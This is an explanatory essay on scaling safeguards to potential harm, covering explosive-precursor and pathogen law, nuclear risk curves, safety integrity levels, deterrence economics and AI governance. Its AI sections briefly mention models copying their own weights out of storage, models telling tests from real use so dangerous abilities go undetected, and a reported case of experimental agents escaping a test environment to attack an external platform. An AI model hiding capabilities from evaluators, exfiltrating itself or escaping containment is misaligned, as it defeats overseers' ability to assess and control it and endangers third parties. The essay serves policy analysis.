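# Matching safeguards to destructive potential, from theft to nuclear weapons to AI

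## How safeguards change as the possible harm grows

A safeguard is any measure that makes a harm less likely or less severe. Examples include the threat of a fine, a lock, a driving test, a sealed laboratory and a limit on the strength of a chemical that shops may sell. The safeguards a society uses depend a good deal on how bad the harm could get. For petty offences, most countries rely on catching the offender afterwards. For things that could kill a crowd or a city's population, they also control who may go near them, where they may be kept and what form they may take.

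The table lists six hazards, roughly in order of the worst harm one incident could cause. The rows for shoplifting, driving and firearms describe common practice, which varies between countries. The explosives row follows European Union law, the pathogens row follows United States law, and the nuclear row follows an international treaty and usual industry practice.

| Hazard | Deterrence | Filtering | Containment | Physical constraint |
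|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shoplifting | Fines, prosecution | Almost none; a shop may bar a known thief | None | Locked cabinets, security tags |
| Driving | Fines, disqualification, prison in the worst cases | Minimum age, driving test, licence | Little beyond crash barriers | Speed humps, speed limiters on lorries |
| Firearms | Prison for misuse and often for illegal possession | Licences or background checks in many countries | Locked storage, shooting ranges | Limits on automatic fire or magazine size in some countries |
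| Explosive precursors | Penalties for breaking the rules on sale and possession | Licence, identity check at sale, reports of suspicious purchases | Secure storage, which authorities weigh before granting a licence | Caps on concentration |
| Dangerous pathogens | Up to ten years in prison for possession alone | Registration, security risk assessment, legitimate need | Biosafety and security rules for laboratories | Little, since a live culture can regrow from a trace |
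| Nuclear material | A crime in every state that has joined the treaty | Licences for operators, vetting of staff | Guarded sites, vaults, shielded containers | Limits on enrichment, scarcity of weapon-usable material |

Deterrence discourages a harmful act by threatening punishment afterward. Filtering lets only some people, requests or purchases through to a dangerous capability. Containment keeps a hazard inside a boundary while people work with it. A physical constraint limits materials, equipment or design to block or slow a harm regardless of anyone's intent. For example, a speed hump slows drivers whether or not they are drunk.

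### What gets added, and what stays

Further down the table, stricter kinds of safeguard are added to the earlier ones, and punishment remains even where the possible harm is greatest. Someone who steals plutonium commits a crime just as a shoplifter does. The main treaty on guarding civilian nuclear material requires member states to punish theft, embezzlement and smuggling of the material, as well as threats and attempts (Centre for International Law, *2005 Amendment to the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material*, 2005). A state that finds a suspect on its territory must extradite the suspect or send the case to its own prosecutors, "without exception whatsoever".

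Theft, at the bottom of the table, fits the pattern less neatly because shops also use physical constraints, such as locked cabinets. But the law mostly lets shopkeepers decide whether to use them, and they can weigh the price of a cabinet against the price of the razor blades inside. The law does not leave that choice to sellers of explosive precursors, the ordinary chemicals people use to make homemade bombs.

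The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1148* (2019) bars members of the public from buying or holding certain explosives precursors above a set concentration. A member state may license some people to have stronger mixtures, but it must first consider whether the applicant needs the substance, whether a weaker one would do, whether the applicant has a criminal record anywhere in the Union, and how the applicant plans to store it. At each sale to a licence holder, the seller must check the buyer's identity and licence and write the quantity on the licence. Sellers must report suspicious purchases to the authorities within 24 hours. The regulation replaced a milder one from 2013, which by the Union's own assessment had not adequately prevented criminals from getting precursors.

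American law on pathogens goes further, because it screens professionals as well as the public. A European business can buy the stronger precursors without a licence once it has shown the seller its identity, trade and intended use. An American laboratory generally has to register with the government before it may hold any of the "select agents", the germs and toxins that worry federal regulators most. A "restricted person", such as a fugitive, someone with a serious criminal conviction or a member of a terrorist organisation, faces up to ten years in prison for holding one. Anyone who holds one without registering faces up to five, according to the 2026 text of the U.S. Code's *§175b Possession by Restricted Persons*, which sets both penalties. To register, a laboratory must pass a security risk assessment by the Attorney General, according to the eCFR, the government's online edition of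 federal regulations. It may then give access only to people with a legitimate need, under the U.S. Code's *42 USC 262a*. The detailed rules, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *42 CFR Part 73*, cover security, biosafety, training, inspections and civil fines.

Efforts to stop a technology from spreading in peacetime mostly began after 1945. Trager (2022), in *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies*, traces them to the atomic bomb, though there were a few forerunners, such as a treaty limit on the size of warships. In the twelfth century the Catholic Church tried to stop Christians from using projectiles against one another, and the Hague Convention of 1899 outlawed poison gas, but those rules governed conduct in war.

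Trager also gives a reason to doubt that the strictness of safeguards depends only on the possible harm. He argues that the conventions on chemical and biological weapons were easier to agree because some powerful countries thought those weapons less effective than others they already had. In his words, "arms control does not happen when it limits the power of the powerful". The nuclear treaty partly supports his argument, since it excludes material that states hold for military purposes and leaves them to protect it themselves. Even for civilian material, states adopted the amendment by consensus in July 2005, but it did not enter into force until May 2016 (International Atomic Energy Agency, *Amendment to the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material*, 2021).

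### How strict, and how many

Grading means setting the strictness of safeguards by the size of the harm they guard against. Layering, which engineers also call defence in depth, means using several safeguards so that harm occurs only if all of them fail. The nuclear treaty lists these as separate principles, though people often confuse them. Under its "graded approach", protection depends on the current threat, the nature of the material, how attractive it is to a thief, and what theft or sabotage could lead to. Under its "defence in depth", protection should include several layers and methods that an adversary would have to overcome or get around. Safeguards can be strict without being layered, as in a vault with one very thick door, or layered without being very strict, as in a corner shop with a bell on the door and a mirror over the aisle.

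Graded schemes usually have tiers, each with an entry test and a set of required safeguards. The European rules on precursors use concentration by weight as the entry test. Anyone may buy a precursor below a first limit. Between that limit and a second, higher one, members of the public may buy only with a licence, which member states may choose not to offer. Members of the public may not buy above the second limit. The Union ended licensing for four chlorates and perchlorates because it found no legitimate public use for them above the first limit. The lightest safeguard, a duty to report suspicious purchases, applies in every tier and at nearly every concentration.

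The nuclear treaty sorts material into categories, and used reactor fuel in the top two may be moved down one while it gives off more than 1 gray of radiation an hour at one metre, without shielding. The treaty does not explain why, but the reason is presumably that a thief who spent a few hours beside such fuel could receive a fatal dose. A physical constraint can apparently replace some of the guards. Otherwise, the treaty lists the factors that should determine the level of protection and leaves each state to weigh them, whereas some safety regulators use a numerical limit on tolerable risk.

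Layers help most when they fail separately. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, includes in its definition that the layers must be independent, so that the others remain when one fails. In a common-cause failure, one event or flaw defeats several safeguards together. For example, a power cut could silence the alarm and also release the electronic locks.

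The House Judiciary Committee's *Effective Prosecution of Possession of Biological Toxins and Agents Act of 2019* (2019) recounts a real case under the law on pathogens. In 2017 police in Georgia answered a hospital call about a man who had tried to make ricin, a poison from castor beans, and had got some on himself. A substance in his car tested positive for ricin. Prosecutors charged him with unregistered possession, but the court dismissed the charge in 2018. The criminal statute identified the forbidden agents by citing two numbered sections of the health department's regulations. In 2005 the department had rearranged those regulations, moving ricin to a section the statute did not mention, and nobody corrected the mistake for over a decade. The bans on possession by restricted persons and on passing agents to unregistered people relied on the same reference, so on the court's reading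 they no longer covered ricin either.

### What makes a hazard severe

Four features of a hazard call for stronger safeguards: how many people one incident can hurt, whether the damage can be undone, how fast it unfolds, and how few people it takes to cause it. Shoplifting rates low on nearly all of them. One person can do it, but the victim is a shop, and money can cover the loss.

Road crashes kill more than a million people a year worldwide, yet a teenager can get a driving licence. There is no known case of anyone setting off a nuclear bomb made from stolen material, yet the safeguards against it are far stricter. Safeguards evidently depend more on the worst single incident than on the yearly toll. A fatal crash usually kills one or two people, and crashes happen often enough for a government to count the deaths, change a rule and see whether the count falls. An engineered epidemic could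 kill more people at the first attempt than road crashes do in a year, with no earlier cases to learn from. The evidence for any safeguard therefore gets thinner towards the top of the table, where the safeguards are strictest.

The features do not always support the same ranking. A bomb made from stolen material would do its damage instantly, but building one would probably take a skilled team. A pathogen spreads over weeks, but one person might be enough to release it, and nobody could recall it. Someone who gave the most weight to how few people are needed could reasonably swap the last two rows.

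For AI, the fullest official list of such features is in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code that developers of the most advanced models can follow to comply with the EU's AI Act. It lists six characteristics that contribute to a "systemic" risk, meaning roughly a risk from the most capable models that could spread widely. Three match the features above: the harm can outpace attempts to stop it, it is hard or impossible to reverse, and a small number of actors can cause a disproportionate effect. A fourth is that one harm can set off others. The last two are that the risk grows with a model's reach and with its capabilities. Growth with capabilities has no real counterpart in the table, because AI developers keep replacing their models with more capable ones, whereas a kilogram of enriched uranium doesn't become more dangerous from one year to the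 next. The chapter does not rank the six characteristics or explain how to weigh them against each other.

### The same question for AI

An AI model is a computer program that learns from data. Training adjusts the numbers that make up the model, called its weights. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing hardware can run the model. A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given time. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download.

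The harms are of two broad kinds, misuse and loss of control. Misuse is harm that a person does with an AI system's help, such as fraud or a cyberattack. Loss of control is harm that an AI system does by acting outside what its operators authorised. In some official texts, the term "loss of control" covers only graver situations. Bengio and colleagues use it for systems operating outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it, and the European Commission uses it for cases where humans can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The broader sense used here also includes a harmful overstep that the operator quickly notices and stops.

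The available safeguards depend on the stage a model has reached. During training, the developer is still changing the weights, and outsiders normally have no access. In internal use, the developer's own staff run the model, for instance to write software. An outsider who wants to misuse the model at this point has to steal the weights first, and the theft may go unnoticed because copying them leaves the originals in place. Loss of control can happen without a theft, since a model with the right tools and network access could exceed its instructions even at this stage. The EU chapter covers both human intruders who take the weights and models that copy their own weights out of secure storage.

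A developer can release a model to the public in two ways. It can keep the weights and answer customers' requests over the internet, which lets it refuse some requests, watch for abuse and withdraw the model later. Or it can publish the weights, after which it cannot recall the copies or filter requests from anyone running the model on their own machines.

Developers test AI models to decide how strict their safeguards should be. A capability evaluation tests whether a model can do a given dangerous thing. One type, an uplift study, compares people who attempt a task with the model's help to people who have, for example, only the internet. A capability threshold is a stated level of ability that triggers stricter safeguards, and a safety case is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Some developers already match safeguards to capability, mostly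 voluntarily. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, typically built on capability thresholds. They also report that several companies released models that year with extra safeguards because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

There is a plain case for tightening the safeguards on AI systems as they become more capable, in the same way as those on the six older hazards. Trager writes that the possible size of AI systems' harmful effects increases with their capability, and the EU chapter already asks for mitigation in proportion to risk. But the comparison assumes that capability is a fair guide to possible harm, and that someone can measure it before the harm occurs. Inspectors can weigh uranium and measure its enrichment, whereas AI developers rely on test results. Bengio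 and colleagues find that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so a dangerous ability could go undetected until after release.

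## Grading the strictness of a safeguard by the size of the harm

Under graded schemes, the worse an accident would be, the rarer it has to be. To work out how much rarer, engineers usually start from expected harm, the frequency of an accident multiplied by its consequence. An accident that kills ten people once a decade and one that kills a million people once in a million years both cause one expected death a year.

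The formula also works in reverse. Suppose a regulator tolerates one expected death a year from a chemical plant, a generous figure that keeps the arithmetic easy. The highest frequency it can accept for an accident is then

f = 1 / N

where f is the number of such accidents per year and N is the number of people each one kills.

If several kinds of accident are possible, their expected deaths add up. A plant with six possible accidents, each exactly at its own limit, would cause six expected deaths a year. *Critical Views on the Application of Some Methods for Evaluating Accident Probabilities* (Beninson and Lindell, 1980) therefore divides the limit by the number of possible accidents. A plant passes if every accident falls under that lower limit. Otherwise, the expected deaths from all the accidents have to be added up.

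### Farmer's curve

In the 1960s, regulators judged reactors mainly by whether they could withstand a fixed list of "design basis accidents". F. R. Farmer, a British nuclear expert, thought this arbitrary (Wellock, 2021, *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*). In 1967 he proposed judging each possible accident by both its probability and its size. He drew a graph with the amount of radioactive iodine released along the bottom and the frequency of the accident up the side. A downward-sloping line separated acceptable accidents from unacceptable ones. He also proposed a limit of 0.01 premature deaths per reactor per year, a hundredth of the figure in the example above.

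Farmer's line fell more steeply than f = 1/N. It had a slope of −1.5 on logarithmic scales, as Griesmeyer and Okrent (1980), in *On the Development of Quantitative Risk Acceptance Criteria*, report, so a release ten times larger had to be about 32 times rarer. Wellock's explanation is that Farmer believed the public minded one large accident more than many small ones. Later British papers changed the slope to −1, which allows the same expected harm at every size. Both versions fit the general formula

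f = T / N^y

where T is the tolerated frequency of an accident that kills one person, and y is 1 for the proportional curve and more than 1 for a steeper one. By 1980, according to Beninson and Lindell, most authors favoured extra weight for large consequences when probabilities were very low.

The amount of iodine released is only a rough guide to deaths, since the same release does more harm near a city. G. H. Kinchin, of the United Kingdom Atomic Energy Authority, therefore plotted the frequency of accidents against deaths. He suggested that Britain's reactors together should pose about the same risk of immediate death as meteorites, and gave each of an assumed 100 reactors a hundredth of that risk. He allowed a frequency 30 times higher for deaths from cancer years later, partly because he thought a distant death preferable to an immediate one.

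In 1977 a British construction research association applied the same idea to structures, proposing that the acceptable chance of a collapse should be inversely proportional to the number of people in or near the structure. It then multiplied that chance by a "social criterion factor" of 0.005 for dams and places of assembly, 0.05 for homes and offices, and 5 for towers and masts. A dam's acceptable chance of collapse was therefore a tenth that of an office block endangering the same number of people.

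Such curves are easy to misread because some limit the frequency of a single accident of a given size, while others limit the combined frequency of all accidents of at least that size. A plant with many moderately bad possible accidents could meet the first limit and exceed the second. Beninson and Lindell complain that even the early uses of Farmer's curve left unclear which limit he meant.

### From a tolerable frequency to a failure probability

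Suppose the chemical plant overheats once every two years, and an automatic shutdown system has to stop the overheating from becoming a disaster. Engineers call each such occasion a demand. To find how reliable the system must be, they divide the tolerable frequency of the disaster by the frequency of demands. The automation company Omron, in *Does The Mode Of Operation Affect How The Safety Integrity Level Is Determined?*, writes this as

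PFD = h / d

where PFD is the average probability of failure on demand, h is the tolerable frequency of the disaster and d is the frequency of demands. If the disaster would kill 100 people, the limit of one expected death a year allows it once a century. The system may then fail in at most 0.01 / 0.5 = 0.02 of demands, or one in 50.

IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, sorts such requirements into four safety integrity levels (SILs). The table shows the bands given by PR electronics, an instrument maker.

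| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Dangerous failures per hour, for systems in frequent or constant use |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in a million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a billion to 1 in 100 million |

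The middle column is for systems that face no more than one demand a year, according to Pepperl+Fuchs, another instrument maker. The shutdown system belongs in that column. The next table gives the system's required level for disasters of different sizes, first on the proportional curve and then on one with Farmer's original slope.

| Deaths in the disaster | Tolerable frequency, f = 1/N | Highest failure probability | Level | Level if f = 1/N^1.5 |
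|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Once in 10 years | 1 in 5 | Less than SIL 1 | SIL 1 |
| 100 | Once in 100 years | 1 in 50 | SIL 1 | SIL 2 |
| 1,000 | Once in 1,000 years | 1 in 500 | SIL 2 | SIL 4 |
| 10,000 | Once in 10,000 years | 1 in 5,000 | SIL 3 | Beyond SIL 4 |
| 100,000 | Once in 100,000 years | 1 in 50,000 | SIL 4 | Beyond SIL 4 |
| 1,000,000 | Once in a million years | 1 in 500,000 | Beyond SIL 4 | Beyond SIL 4 |

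Even the strictest level, SIL 4, is not enough for a disaster that would kill a million people, so the company has to reduce the hazard itself. On the proportional curve the required failure probability is 1 / (N × d), so making the overheating rarer or the disaster smaller relaxes the requirement. SIL 4 only goes down to one failure in 100,000 demands, so the plant must overheat no more than once in ten years, or hold so little of the chemical that a disaster would kill at most 200,000 people. On the steeper curve a plant that could kill a million may overheat only once in 10,000 years, and the company would probably do better to use a different chemical. A second shutdown system might also help, provided that the same flaw could not disable both.

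Under a 1978 Canadian proposal for licensing reactors, applicants had to assume that their special safety systems would fail at least once in every 1,000 times they were needed, even if their calculations showed a lower failure rate. Griesmeyer and Okrent explain that this rule made up for uncertainty in the calculations and forced designers to work on both preventing accidents and limiting their effects.

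### Judgement and cost

Many graded schemes, including the biosafety levels for laboratories and the categories of nuclear material, use no calculated frequency. Even the guidance in IEC 61508, *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010), includes qualitative as well as quantitative ways to choose a level.

The graded approach of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) also relies largely on judgement. The strictness of controls depends on the likelihood of an accident as well as its possible consequences. The approach also applies to regulators' own work, so they should spend more time inspecting a large power reactor than a small research reactor. The IAEA's *Application of a Graded Approach in Regulating Nuclear Installations* (2021) sets out three steps. First, the regulator identifies the decision it must make, such as how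 often to inspect. It then lists and ranks the factors that affect safety, including the reactor's power, the quality of its containment, how well proven the technology is and how many people live nearby. Finally, it combines these factors, typically by professional judgement.

This lets a regulator consider factors that a curve leaves out, such as whether an emergency plan would work at a particular site. But two regulators could rank the same factors differently. The IAEA acknowledges that countries understand and apply the approach in different ways, and that most of its peer reviews of national regulators have led to recommendations or suggestions about the approach.

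Britain adds a test of cost. Its workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), divides risks into three bands. In the top band, a company must reduce the risk almost regardless of cost, according to HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which covers sites with major accident hazards. In the bottom band, it can generally rely on up-to-date codes and good practice. In the middle band, it must show that the risk is "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP, and the larger the risk, the more thorough the demonstration must be. Under a 1949 court ruling, *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a company can refuse a safety measure only if the cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove, so it must still adopt a measure that costs slightly more than the harm it prevents.

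Industry widely uses the band boundaries in HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, according to the safety consultants Burnup and Smith. For a member of the public, the top band is above a one in 10,000 chance of death a year, and the bottom band is below one in a million. An accident that could kill 50 or more people is intolerable if it is more likely than once in 5,000 years. For exactly 50 deaths, this limit works out to 0.01 expected deaths a year, the same as Farmer's figure for a reactor.

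The result of a cost test depends on which harms the analyst counts. Griesmeyer and Okrent describe efforts to reduce the damage that smoke from power stations did to local people's health. Building taller chimneys was more cost-effective than removing more sulphur from the smoke, but it kept the sulphur in the air longer, and the sulphur fell as acid rain far away.

### Accidents too rare to count

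A major accident rate of one in a million per reactor per year is too low to confirm by observation. Even if 1,000 reactors ran without a major accident, it would take about 3,000 years to show with 95 per cent confidence that the rate was below that level. Regulators therefore have to rely on calculation, and early calculations gave very different results.

In the mid-1960s the U.S. Atomic Energy Commission, which then both promoted and regulated nuclear power, obtained two estimates of the chance of a major reactor accident. One was at most one accident in 500 years of reactor operation, which could still mean two a year among 1,000 reactors. The other was between one in 100 million and one in 10 quadrillion per year. Wellock reports that the commission's regulatory staff considered the estimates useless. In a later dispute over how often a reactor would fail to shut down when needed, General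 Electric claimed odds of less than one in 400 trillion. Experts in three countries put the odds between one in 100 and one in 10,000. One of these experts had allowed for common-cause failures, such as a manufacturing defect that had disabled shutdown relays at a West German reactor.

A risk calculation can be useful even when its final number is unreliable. The *Reactor Safety Study* of 1975 estimated the risk of a reactor accident by adding up the probabilities of many chains of component failures. Critics found flawed calculations and incomplete data, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission partly rejected the study in 1979. But the study was better at finding weak points than at showing that reactors met a numerical target. It had identified key weaknesses that led to the accident at Three Mile Island that year.

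Bowen, a British writer on risk, opposed setting a stricter frequency limit for catastrophic accidents because companies could hardly prove they met it. He proposed keeping the ordinary limit of one in 100,000 a year but requiring about 99 per cent confidence that a plant met it. Poor data would then count against the plant, though someone would still have to judge how much confidence the data supported.

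Deliberate harm is even harder to grade this way. The Canadian proposal had trouble with sabotage because its method dealt with equipment breakdowns. Engineers can estimate how often a worn valve will fail from the record of other valves, but they can't estimate sabotage the same way, because a saboteur can wait until the backup system is off for repairs.

Multiplying an accident's probability by its consequence can mislead even when the probability is correct. Beninson and Lindell cite an accident from a German study in which people's individual radiation doses would add up to 420 million man-rem. The expected dose from such an accident, for 25 reactors over 30 years, is 6 man-rem, which seems negligible. But the actual dose would be either zero or at least 420 million man-rem.

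### Many small harms or one large one

On the proportional curve, a million deaths at once count the same as one death a year for a million years. Griesmeyer and Okrent argue that the two differ because a society can plan for steady losses, but a catastrophe may exceed its ability to recover. For example, hospitals can prepare for the usual number of road crashes, but not for the loss of most of a city, including the hospitals. This is a good argument for a steeper curve where death tolls are very large. It does little to justify giving an accident that kills ten people more than ten times the weight of an accident that kills one, since a city would recover from either.

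A steeper curve also costs more to meet. A slope of −1.5 limits a disaster that kills a million people to 0.001 expected deaths a year, whereas the proportional curve allows one. Moving to the stricter limit therefore prevents slightly less than one expected death a year. If that cost a billion pounds, spending the money on safer road junctions might save far more people. The construction association that proposed the social criterion factor had a similar worry, and suggested capping what builders should spend to prevent a failure.

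### When nobody knows the worst case

All these calculations require an estimate of deaths. For a reactor, that estimate has a physical upper limit, because the reactor cannot release more iodine than its core, stored fuel, waste and filters contain. Even so, experts have changed their minds about the worst case. American regulators used to rely on the containment building to hold in radioactivity, whatever happened to the reactor. In 1966 experts realised that a molten core in the new, larger reactors might break through it. Alvin Weinberg, who directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory, recalled that until then the consequence of even the worst accident had been "zero". Afterwards, the industry had to argue that a severe accident was possible but very unlikely.

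If a hazard has no upper limit, the proportional curve doesn't limit the total harm, because each tenfold increase in size allows another expected death a year. With a slope of −1.5, the table's rows would add up to less than half an expected death a year, however many there were. But someone would still have to show that each larger disaster was rare enough, including disasters nobody had thought of.

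Another option is to limit the consequence regardless of its probability. An October 1960 letter on reactor siting to the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, now in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's files, took this approach. Its writers held that even the most serious accident possible, including one that experts did not consider credible, should not kill catastrophic numbers of people. They rejected simply matching the safety record of other industries, partly because they knew too little about the probability of reactor accidents. Beninson and Lindell likewise think that a society may refuse a very large new kind of harm, however unlikely it is.

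Setting a limit of this kind doesn't require an estimate of how often the harm will occur, but it does require a believable upper bound on the damage. For a reactor, engineers can start from the amount of radioactive material in the building, but they have no comparable starting point for a pathogen that spreads from person to person or an AI model that people can copy.

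## Deterring harm by punishment

Deterrence doesn't require anyone to estimate the worst case in advance. If a dam fails, a court can count the victims and then set the penalty. When the threat of punishment succeeds, nobody has to inspect every dam or question every engineer. But it works only on people who expect the penalty and mind it enough to change what they do.

### The price of an offence

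Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay that first appeared in 1968, treats offending as an ordinary choice. A person commits an offence if he expects to get more from it than from spending the same time and resources on something else. On this view criminals have the same basic motives as everyone else, but face different costs and benefits. In the simplest case, where a person cares only about the average result and has no better use for his time, he offends if

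G > p × f

where G is his gain, p is the probability of punishment and f is its severity, measured in money. Stigler (1974), in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, gives the example of a $1,000 fine with a one-in-ten chance of conviction, which makes an expected punishment of $100. Someone who stands to gain $150 would offend, and someone who stands to gain $50 would not. Becker puts prison into the same units by adding a prisoner's lost earnings to the value he places on his freedom, so the same sentence costs a well-paid person more.

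A government could get the same expected punishment from a $200 fine with a one-in-two chance of conviction or a $100,000 fine with a one-in-1,000 chance. The second needs far fewer police. Becker finds that if offenders cared only about the average punishment, the cheapest policy would be to catch almost nobody and punish those few very severely. He suggests that this saving helps explain why English-speaking countries in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries combined harsh sentences with a low chance of capture.

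Real people also care about risk. A cautious person fears the rare $100,000 fine more than the frequent $200 one, while a gambler fears it less. Judges had long said that the chance of being caught deters more than the sentence. Becker shows that if they are right, offenders must behave like gamblers.

His aim was to minimise the total cost of crime, which is different from minimising crime. He writes the total as

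L = D + C + b × p × f × O

where D is the damage from offences minus what the offenders gain, C is the cost of catching and convicting people, and O is the number of offences. The last term is the cost of the punishments themselves. The factor b is about zero for fines, which only move money from one person to another, and more than one for prison, which costs taxpayers as well as prisoners. A society that minimises L will put up with some shoplifting, because stopping all of it would cost more than the stolen goods. With a harm that could kill a million people, D swamps the other terms, and almost any spending on enforcement would be worthwhile if it worked.

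### Why penalties have to rise with the harm

Stigler pointed out a problem with setting enormous penalties for every crime. If a thief loses a hand for taking five dollars, he may as well take $5,000. If the courts execute people for minor assault as well as for murder, an attacker has no reason to stop at assault, and some reason to kill the witness. Stigler called the extra discouragement against committing a more serious crime marginal deterrence. To preserve it, the expected penalty has to rise at least as fast as the expected gain, so that an offender never comes out ahead by choosing the larger crime over the smaller one. Part of the rise comes from a higher probability of being caught, because the police search harder for a murderer than for a pickpocket.

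Marginal deterrence is therefore a form of grading, but it stops working for the most serious harms. A limit on the frequency of accidents can keep falling as the number of deaths rises, but a state that imprisons people for life for one murder can add little punishment for ten. Someone who already expects the maximum sentence faces no further penalty for killing a million people instead of ten.

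Very large crimes also give the police fewer chances. If each offence carries a probability p of detection, the probability of at least one detection in n offences is

1 − (1 − p)^n

A shoplifter with a 10 per cent chance of being caught at each theft has an 88 per cent chance of being caught at least once in 20 thefts. Stigler concludes that criminals have a strong incentive to make a few attempts at very large sums. Someone planning a single catastrophic attack avoids the risk that builds up over repeated crimes, and an arrest afterwards comes too late for the victims.

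### Being caught matters more than the sentence

Becker cites two early studies of American states in which the chance of conviction usually affected crime more than the length of the sentence. In *Deterrence*, which restates and refines his 2013 review of the research, Nagin puts little trust in studies from that period. They could not separate the effect of the threat of punishment from the effect of locking offenders up, or show whether punishment was changing the crime rate or the reverse.

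Nagin relies instead on five later studies of the threat of prison. In a randomised trial, people who owed court fines were much more likely to pay when they faced a short, imminent spell in jail. Under California's "three strikes" law, people with two serious convictions faced 25 years or more in prison for a third. Their arrest rate was about 20 per cent lower than that of similar people who had been tried for two serious offences but convicted of only one. The extra years in prison probably cost far more than the crimes they prevented. In Richmond, Virginia, longer federal sentences for gun crimes had no apparent effect.

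The other two studies looked at young people who had just become old enough for the adult courts, where sentences are much heavier. In Florida, offending barely changed at 18. In a national survey, young men who reached that age raised their estimate of the chance of being jailed for stealing a car by 5.2 percentage points, but there was no convincing sign that they committed less crime.

Nagin concludes that the first weeks of a punishment deter crime, but that adding years to a long sentence deters little more. He also thinks the chance of arrest matters more than the chance of prison, because someone can lose a job or his family's respect through an arrest alone.

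In *Criminal Deterrence*, a review of about 20 years of economics research, Chalfin and McCrary (2017) find considerable evidence that crime responds to police, and much less that it responds to the severity of punishment. In a separate study of American cities between 1960 and 2010, they estimate that 10 per cent more police reduces crime by about 5 per cent, when each crime is weighted by its cost. Deterrence accounts for only part of that reduction, because some of it comes from arrests that take offenders off the street. *A location discrete choice model of crime* estimates that 10 per cent more patrol time in an area reduces violent crime there by 2.6 per cent.

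*Fifteen Minutes per Day Keeps the Violence Away* reports a randomised trial in which officers made a single 15-minute foot patrol through violent neighbourhoods on some days and not on others. The harm from serious public violence was 44 per cent lower on patrol days. Reports of violence and robbery fell less, from 0.15 to 0.11 per neighbourhood per day, so much of the difference in harm came from crimes being less serious. A few very serious cases could therefore have changed the result.

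*Crime and punishment in times of pandemics* notes that several newer studies, which better separate cause from coincidence, do find that penalties deter crime. Harsher punishment probably has some effect, but a smaller one than more certain punishment, and its effect is smaller still where sentences are already long. All these studies deal with crimes common enough to measure statistically, and catastrophic attacks are too rare for that.

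### When the offender cannot pay

A company usually has to pay for the harm it causes, a duty called liability. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the economist Steven Shavell asked when a society should rely on liability and when it should set rules in advance. Shavell argues that liability works better when the company knows more about the risk than the regulator does, and when lawsuits after rare accidents cost less than checking everyone all the time. Regulation works better when the company could not pay for the full harm, and when it might escape a lawsuit, for instance because the harm appears years later or nobody can show who caused it.

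For the largest harms, both conditions that favour regulation are likely to hold. Shavell explored the first in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). A company that cannot pay for all the harm it might do has too little reason to take care and too much reason to engage in dangerous activities.

If a firm worth $100 billion has a one-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $2 trillion of harm, the expected harm is $2 trillion / 1,000 = $2 billion a year. But the firm can lose only what it has, so its expected liability is at most $100 billion / 1,000 = $0.1 billion a year. The next table keeps the probability the same and changes the size of the harm.

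| Harm if the accident happens | Expected harm per year | Highest expected liability per year | Share of the harm the firm could pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | $10 million | $10 million | 100% |
| $100 billion | $100 million | $100 million | 100% |
| $2 trillion | $2 billion | $100 million | 5% |
| $20 trillion | $20 billion | $100 million | 0.5% |

Suppose a safeguard costing $500 million a year would eliminate the $2 trillion risk. It would save society four times its cost, but a firm that considered only its own liability would refuse to buy it, because it would lose $400 million a year by doing so. Higher damages would make no difference, because $100 billion already bankrupts the firm. The real incentive is probably weaker, since part of a company's value disappears when it goes bankrupt.

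Compulsory insurance could help. An insurer that had to cover the whole $2 trillion would charge at least $2 billion a year and might insist on the safeguard. But few insurers, if any, could pay such a claim, so the insurer might also have too little at stake to require the safeguard.

Another remedy is to punish near misses. The flaw that could cause the catastrophe might also cause a small accident about once in 20 years. If so, a $40 billion penalty for each small accident, which the firm could pay, would bring the expected liability back to $2 billion a year. But a court would then have to estimate how bad the small accident might have been, and deterrence was supposed to avoid that guesswork.

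### When the offender cannot be deterred or found

Death is the most severe punishment, and suicide attackers have already accepted it because they care more about the attack than about their own lives. Other attackers expect to survive and go ahead despite the risk of execution. In 1995, members of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and injuring more than 5,000, even though Japan had the death penalty. Such cases don't show that the penalty deterred nobody, because people who gave up a plan out of fear seldom appear in the records.

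Punishment deters an attacker less if he expects to stay anonymous. If he puts the chance of being traced at one in 1,000, a penalty he values at $10 million deters him about as much as a certain loss of $10,000. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, a proposal for national security policy on AI, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) warn that AI-assisted cyberattacks may be harder to trace, and that attackers who expect to stay hidden have more reason to try. A government might also blame the wrong country and retaliate against it. A wrongful accusation does damage even without retaliation. Stigler notes that, for ordinary crime, punishing innocent people reduces the advantage of obeying the law.

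### Liability for AI developers

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, on 16 November 2026 because its experimental agents had escaped a test environment in July and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), Bonta's office called the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI had chosen to test models it knew were dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight.

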